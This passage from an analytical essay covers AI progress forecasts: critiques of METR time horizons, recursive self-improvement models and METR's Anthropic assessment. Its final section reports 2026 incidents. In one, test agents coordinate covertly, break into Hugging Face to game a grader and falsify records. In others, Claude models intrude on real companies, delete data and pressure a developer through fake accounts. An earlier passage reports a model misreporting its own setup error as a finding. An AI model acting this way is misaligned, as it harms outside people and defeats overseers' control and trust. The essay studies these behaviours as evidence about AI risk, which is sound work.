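Ge and colleagues' underlying idea is harder to refute, because they said that progress would plateau unless another breakthrough came along. They also prove that a series of staggered S-curves, multiplied together, can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. On this view, an exponential trend reflects regular breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that they will keep coming. METR has replied to proposals for an S-curve that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

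Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI, separately from how long it took people. They found tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes to be about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere in METR's range of tasks, each doubling of the time people took added a fairly constant amount of difficulty.

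Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But they found that an abstract score for each system's ability rose in almost the same pattern as the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Steady growth in the ability score and exponential growth in time horizons are therefore nearly the same finding in different units. They also warn that the pattern could change for tasks longer than those in the suite, because difficulty might increase faster with length or hardly increase at all.

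Cotra suggests that long software projects may be easier for AI systems than expected from their length, because they can be divided. A month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to split because each step depends on the last. If big projects are bundles of week-long ones, a team of AI systems that can handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months of skilled work. She thinks it may still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, in which case time horizons would soon stop being a useful measure.

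### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error that makes every time horizon too long by the same factor changes the level of the curve but not its doubling time. If all of METR's figures were twice as long as they should be, models would reach each horizon one doubling time later than the curve shows, or about four months later at the recent rate. An error that grows as tasks get longer also changes the slope, so it distorts projections more the further they extend.

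Many of the technical criticisms mainly affect the level of measured capability. In a research note, METR recalculated the results in several reasonable ways and focused mostly on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limits of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Delay with four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | None |
| Leave out tasks that anyone can read online | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
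| Use another reasonable success curve | As low as about 8 hours | Up to 2.5 months |
| Correct for random errors in human times | About 8.5 hours, very uncertain | 2 months |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | Less than 1 month |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models may have seen the answers to them in training. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' time horizons by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 was an exception. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks involve.

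*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could have improved its score on the original suite without ever seeing the test. The suite had very few tasks of two to four hours, and many of those were publicly described cybersecurity contests, so a company could have trained on similar ones. One company doing this would produce a misleading jump, and if all of them gradually did more of it, the whole trend would become too steep.

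The other alternative success curves show that better performance can lower a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted logistic curve shallower. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A difference of a few hours between two models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

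The human task times are less reliable than the published figures suggest. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, and it found that a fifth of such estimates were wrong by a factor of more than four. Random errors hardly affect the slope of the trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. But as one of the original paper's main authors at METR acknowledges, most of the longer tasks have only estimates, and if these are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. For example, if the best time horizon rose from 30 minutes to an apparent eight hours in 16 months, it would have doubled every four months. If the longest tasks really took half as long as the experts estimated, the true horizon would be four hours and the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

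Differences between kinds of work are much larger than any of these errors. METR's follow-up research found that time horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen. If time horizons double every four months, a gap of that size is a delay of 21 to 27 months. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it examined, so the domains differ mainly in level. The measure may not apply at all to some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite research finding that, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time a task took people was a weak predictor of whether AI could do it.

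The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR agrees, and found that AI systems did substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work instead of running automatic tests on it. The difference could also affect the slope of the trend, because companies use reinforcement learning to train models on the sort of task that a program can grade. If AI improves faster on these tasks than on others, a curve drawn from them will increasingly overstate what it can do in an ordinary job.

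METR's November tests support this concern, though they can't measure how fast the gap is changing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology thesis, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

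### The Epoch Capabilities Index and real work

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, so that it doesn't depend on a single suite. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. However, the scores have no everyday meaning. A time horizon of 12 hours refers to something a person does in 12 hours, whereas an ECI score of 166 only shows how a model compares with others.

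Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Small gaps don't mean much, though, since Epoch had previously scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169. A single score also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

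Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated depends on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text faster than their earlier trend, while the ECI has stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several tokens, or pieces of text, in their output. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecast in November, also points to an acceleration.

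Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

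In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. A person who made that mistake unsupervised could waste months of research. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

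In November Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. These are one small organisation's tasks, graded by people whose jobs are at stake, so the results may not apply elsewhere. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. But progress on such a test could matter suddenly, because AI saves little time while its work needs thorough checking, and almost no checking is needed once the work is reliably good enough. Epoch had already removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and staff had partly automated it.

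Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If that ratio stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, the real horizons would lag by about 20 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, which would mean the trend overstates the growth rate. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, and the benchmark figures in his comparison are extrapolations. Still, his comparison is the most direct evidence so far that AI systems may do better on tidy tasks than on real work.

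### From a task score to a catastrophe

Even if these problems disappeared, a month-long time horizon would not show that a system could cause a catastrophe. METR's tasks have no opponent who notices what the system is doing and tries to stop it, and failing a task has no consequences. An attempt to seize power would face opponents, and failure would have consequences. It would probably also involve persuading people and controlling physical equipment, and time horizons for those activities may be far shorter.

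A plan with many necessary steps also needs much more than 50% reliability on each step. A ten-step plan whose steps each succeed half the time works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it works 11% of the time, and at 99% it works 90% of the time. METR says it can't measure 99% time horizons without a much larger and better set of tasks.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. With five independent attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success rises to 97%, and the ten-step plan works 73% of the time. But the attempts aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A system that fails at a step once will often keep failing at it, and each failure gives people another chance to notice.

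A system with a low score could still be dangerous. Cybersecurity is among the domains with long time horizons, and a system could do great damage there even if it were poor at physical tasks and visual design. A malicious person could also supply the goals, judgement and physical help that a model lacks. METR measures one system working alone, whereas a company may run thousands of copies that divide up the work.

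## Whether AI research will speed itself up

Near-term forecasts depend most on how well AI systems can do AI research. Thousands of copies of a model could work on it at once, and whatever they discovered would improve the next model.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

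"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the cycle could slow down as improvements get harder to find, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect it to speed up rather than slow down.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists who study growth use an equation that makes the missing condition explicit. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵇ × Rᶜ

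The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent c measures how much extra effort increases that speed. If c is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If c is 0.5, doubling the effort makes it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

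Now suppose AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of the software is then proportional to

Aᶜ⁻ᵇ

and progress accelerates only if c exceeds b. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If c is smaller, software keeps improving but more and more slowly, even with no humans left in the process.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product (a simple Cobb-Douglas function). If the number of chips stays fixed, using AI to double the labour raises research effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if half of c exceeds b.

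| c | b | Computing power for experiments | Fifth doubling of software quality, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Grows with labour | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Grows with labour | 12 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Grows with labour | 21 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Fixed | 16 months |

With c at 0.6 and b at 0.4, a shortage of chips is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. The shortage may be milder in practice, because companies keep buying chips and better software can get more experiments out of each one. It could also be worse, because under the square-root formula extra labour can make up for missing chips without limit, but some ideas need a test of a certain size however clever the researcher is.

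In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated that harsher case with a researcher who tests one idea at a time and whose intelligence affects only the choice of idea, not how long the test takes. A researcher who always picks a good idea can be at most ten times as fast as one who knowingly picks a good idea a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. When tests were slow, as in the physical sciences, even the perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish as when they were quick and digital. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck from testing is weakest in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but training a large model can still take months.

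### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

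METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

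Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The evidence they could publish relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
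| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to fit them. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

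Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, but he finds this hard to believe given the unreleased internal models. However, a forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. How much of the progress came from a jump matters for forecasting, because a jump from introducing a larger model need not happen again.

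METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI's help they now try far more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers had told METR of "signs of life" there.

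Salvaggio points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for rapid progress was worth a lot of money. But in August the company had publicly estimated its speed-up at less than a factor of two, while its private report called a factor above two plausible. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The lower public estimate makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though it doesn't make the benchmark scores a better guide to open-ended work.

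### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. AI help has sped up only the improvement in methods. If better methods accounted for half of the earlier growth, methods would now have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

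Researchers need experiments to find better methods, and experiments need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, so labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to keep the new pace. She estimates that labour has to speed up roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. This would be as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten working days for each day that passed outside, which is more than giving each researcher nine assistants.

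Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, calculated a more than twofold speed-up from the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day by the second quarter of 2026. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up all employees' work fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which suggests that doubling the pace of AI progress might need somewhat less than Cotra's tenfold speed-up.

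Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. The next table assumes that methods accounted for half of the earlier growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It omits her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Required pace of improvement in methods | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
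| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The rates that would not have surprised METR, from 1.3 to 3, therefore correspond to researchers working 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

Cotra then considers what happens if faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further. She writes that a "naive extrapolation" of this compounding implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one. The next 12 months would bring two years of progress at the old rate if the pace held steady, but more than four years' worth if compounding doubled the pace every six months.

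We can't tell from METR's published data which of these futures to expect. The data show that AI help has raised the pace of research, but in the simple model this happens whenever AI takes over a large share of the work, whatever the values of b and c. How the pace changes afterwards depends on whether c exceeds b. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That supports Cotra, but the details of the bottlenecks are among the things Anthropic removed. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 isn't independent support, because it uses the same METR estimate and because Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on Cotra's essay.

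### Reasons to think the loop is too weak

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated the loop's strength, c divided by b, at between 0.1 and 0.2. To sustain itself, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, reaching a value of 1. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that he could be the latest in a long line of forecasters to underestimate it (Naam 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

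*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons for doubting that one will happen. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed research up by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment has made that last point out of date, at least for Anthropic. The other points could still be right, because a company can double its pace once without having a feedback loop strong enough to double it again.

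The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending. Smith reports that they found AI progress was accelerating but each unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simple model, this means b is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because c could be larger than b. Past spending is an imperfect guide to c, since it mostly paid for human researchers and chips, and a company can copy an AI researcher far more cheaply than it can train a human.

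The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because growth usually runs into limits. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process that needs several inputs can go no faster than the scarcest one allows. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He thinks Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of an intelligence explosion do not overcome these objections.

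Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the unit of measurement, much as growth in time horizons does. His demand for strong evidence is harder to answer, and a year of data from one company doesn't meet it. However, even a short explosion could be dangerous. If AI were already nearly as good as the best human researchers, two years of acceleration might be enough to create systems that people couldn't control, even if progress later slowed.

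Narayanan, who co-wrote the normal-technology thesis, objects to treating the delegation of tasks to AI as evidence of faster progress. He was responding in September to an Anthropic chart of how much research work its models were doing. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have now more or less reached that point. They ship software moderately faster, he says, but still need people, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with humans still doing the hard-to-specify but essential work between tasks.

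Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and their ideas converge. METR's assessment addresses only part of his objection. It measured how fast the finished models improved rather than how many tasks Anthropic had delegated, but people were still directing the research. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is worth preserving to keep control, and that governments should regulate attempts to remove it.

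### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes the improvement to thousands of rounds of practice and answers that a computer can check, and he thinks AI research offers both.

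Patel's main example of a narrow test in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training. A computer can score this automatically, and more capable models usually score better. Researchers could also measure how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel argues that improvements found on narrow tests often help with other tasks, as happened with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which its inventors first built for translation. Once AI is good enough at this research, he expects it to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

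A reader objected that much of the difficulty is in defining a good measure and getting the data to train on it. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The data explained more of the progress than the designs did. It had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples, which didn't require expertise in other fields. An AI that was good only at machine learning might therefore make the same kind of improvement.

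This is a good reply to the claim that AI research has no checkable answers, but the comparison with mathematics fails because AI research can take much more computing power to check. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computing power. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes a lot of computing power. Salvaggio also argues that practice on checkable tasks makes models better at those tasks without necessarily improving the other abilities that self-improvement requires. Someone still has to decide which question to ask and when to abandon a failing approach.

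### Tests of automated research

Kirgis and colleagues tested those two abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers, without showing them the papers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the original researchers graded the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both results. Salvaggio reports that the agents made poor use of feedback and carried on when an approach had obviously failed. Two questions are a very small sample, and Narayanan, who was involved in the research, says that newer models may soon overcome these weaknesses.

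Smith also cites Theo Jaffee, who noted that, in data from OpenAI's own research, AI had not yet fully automated even the smaller research tasks. Partial automation can still save researchers time, and the saving grows quickly as agents improve.

Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task herself. At a 25% success rate she saves 15 minutes per task on average, and at 50% she saves an hour. But even at 50%, she gets through these tasks only 1.5 times as fast, far short of tenfold. The example leaves out experiments that nobody would have tried without AI, which Anthropic's researchers described as an important benefit. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success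 rate would understate the gain.

Neither the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues nor OpenAI's data showed an AI system that could run a research programme by itself. METR's finding doesn't require one, because AI can double a company's pace by making its human researchers faster. Cotra's extrapolation requires the speed-up to keep growing, and the decisions that people still make would eventually limit that growth unless AI learned to make them too.

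### Danger without an explosion

Noah Smith, an economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that safety discussions should centre on one. In his introduction, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

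Smith's point limits how much the case for near-term risk is weakened if the sceptics are right about the loop. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, four more years would still bring as much progress as eight years used to. A system could also help someone make a pathogen or break into important computer networks well before it could design its own successor.

A steadier pace would still give developers and governments more time to respond to early accidents than an intelligence explosion would. It would also make one company less likely to get so far ahead that nobody else's systems could help contain its mistakes.

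## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

If misaligned AI would try to escape human control, weaker systems should already show early signs of it. They should sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, gain access to things that help them do so, and hide this from the people running them. Investigations of several break-ins by AI agents in 2026 found unintended goals and a lot of unauthorised access, but few attempts to hide from the people running the agents.

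### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to retrieve secret data, called the "flag", from a target program. The instructions named one security flaw and warned that an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

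Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, got into its servers and copied private records. The investigators found that roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research prototype. OpenAI had not intended to release the prototype, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

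The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their work was graded. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Many of them had an impossible task, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be attacked through the named flaw. The agents expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

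The investigators used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. None tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the agents' reasoning about falsification was about the automated grader, not people.

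This account of their motives has weaknesses. It is based mostly on what the agents wrote as they worked. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, the company chose the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed in advance on seven questions. There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often adopted the agents' point of view. OpenAI had also deactivated the prototype, so nobody could rerun it under different conditions.

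### The intrusions by Claude models

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
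|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after recognising a real company | Part of a replica of the internet, until the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
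| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times in all to give up, and broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with the evidence edited. Just before the model committed to publishing a package, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

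Anthropic also showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had said so about 1% of the time in the original run. Anthropic concluded that the models showed *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue) and *recklessness* (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task). It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

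In a fifth case, which looks worse in some ways, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Mythos 5 therefore tried to deceive a person, though not one of its testers.

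### Four explanations

The incidents have at least four possible explanations, and each predicts that something different would stop the behaviour.

| Explanation | What should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is real | Good evidence that the target is real |
| Reckless pursuit of the assigned task | A chance to drop the task without penalty |
| A learned habit of gaming scores | Training that no longer rewards cheating |
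| A standing drive for power | None of these, since the system would want access for its own sake |

Poor judgement can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran that case with a record showing that the business was years old, the model engaged with the company's site 67% of the time, compared with 69% before. Its behaviour depended on whether it treated access as permitted. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

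Recklessness fits the Claude cases better. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. In reruns from the point where the model lost its target, it always gave up within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without being told this, but the command for doing so didn't work.

The Hugging Face attack was an attempt to fool a grader, so score-gaming is its most natural explanation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested eight of its production models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such an attack, but not that it produced this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*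 reports that METR wants companies to trace the motives behind serious incidents back to training. The scope that OpenAI had agreed with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The best evidence for something like a drive for power is that the OpenAI agents did more than pursue their own scores. They shared discoveries that didn't help them, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators categorised, 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, but the access mostly served the cheating project. Some agents also agreed to end their own runs early, which would be strange if they were determined to survive, although several thought they could no longer succeed at their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents cooperated simply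 because training had taught them to work together in certain situations.

Anthropic favours recklessness combined with biased reasoning as the explanation, while Wijk and colleagues favour an attempt to beat the grader. The two explanations are compatible, since a model rewarded in training only for high scores might well learn to keep going almost regardless of the consequences. Neither investigation found a persistent drive for power.

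The instrumental convergence argument for takeover requires only that access be useful for whatever the system is trying to do, and hundreds of agents broke into a company because it might help them pass a test. This is much better evidence than OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, because the agents planned the attack in words and often knew that it was out of bounds.

### Were the incidents provoked?

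Sceptics reply that the testers largely caused this behaviour. They instructed the models to hack, switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and in many cases set tasks with no legitimate solution. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted ExploitGym retired, because impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither company's intrusions would have happened without prompting.

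The critics are right that these cases are weak evidence of how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of about 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. In the AISI test the rate was 9 in 43, nearly 5,000 times as high. The first rate covers many models and exercises, while the second covers one unusually aggressive model with open internet access. Neither can be applied to a model helping someone with a spreadsheet. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, though its first search had missed one of the four incidents.

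Provocation is a weaker excuse for what the models did, because being unable to complete an assigned test doesn't justify breaking into systems outside it. The security company's database, Opus 4.7's user records and Hugging Face were all real. The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted workspace in 59% of runs on simulated programming and data-engineering jobs that couldn't be finished inside it. Companies will give agents impossible tasks by accident, and some of those agents will have internet access.

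### From a break-in to a takeover

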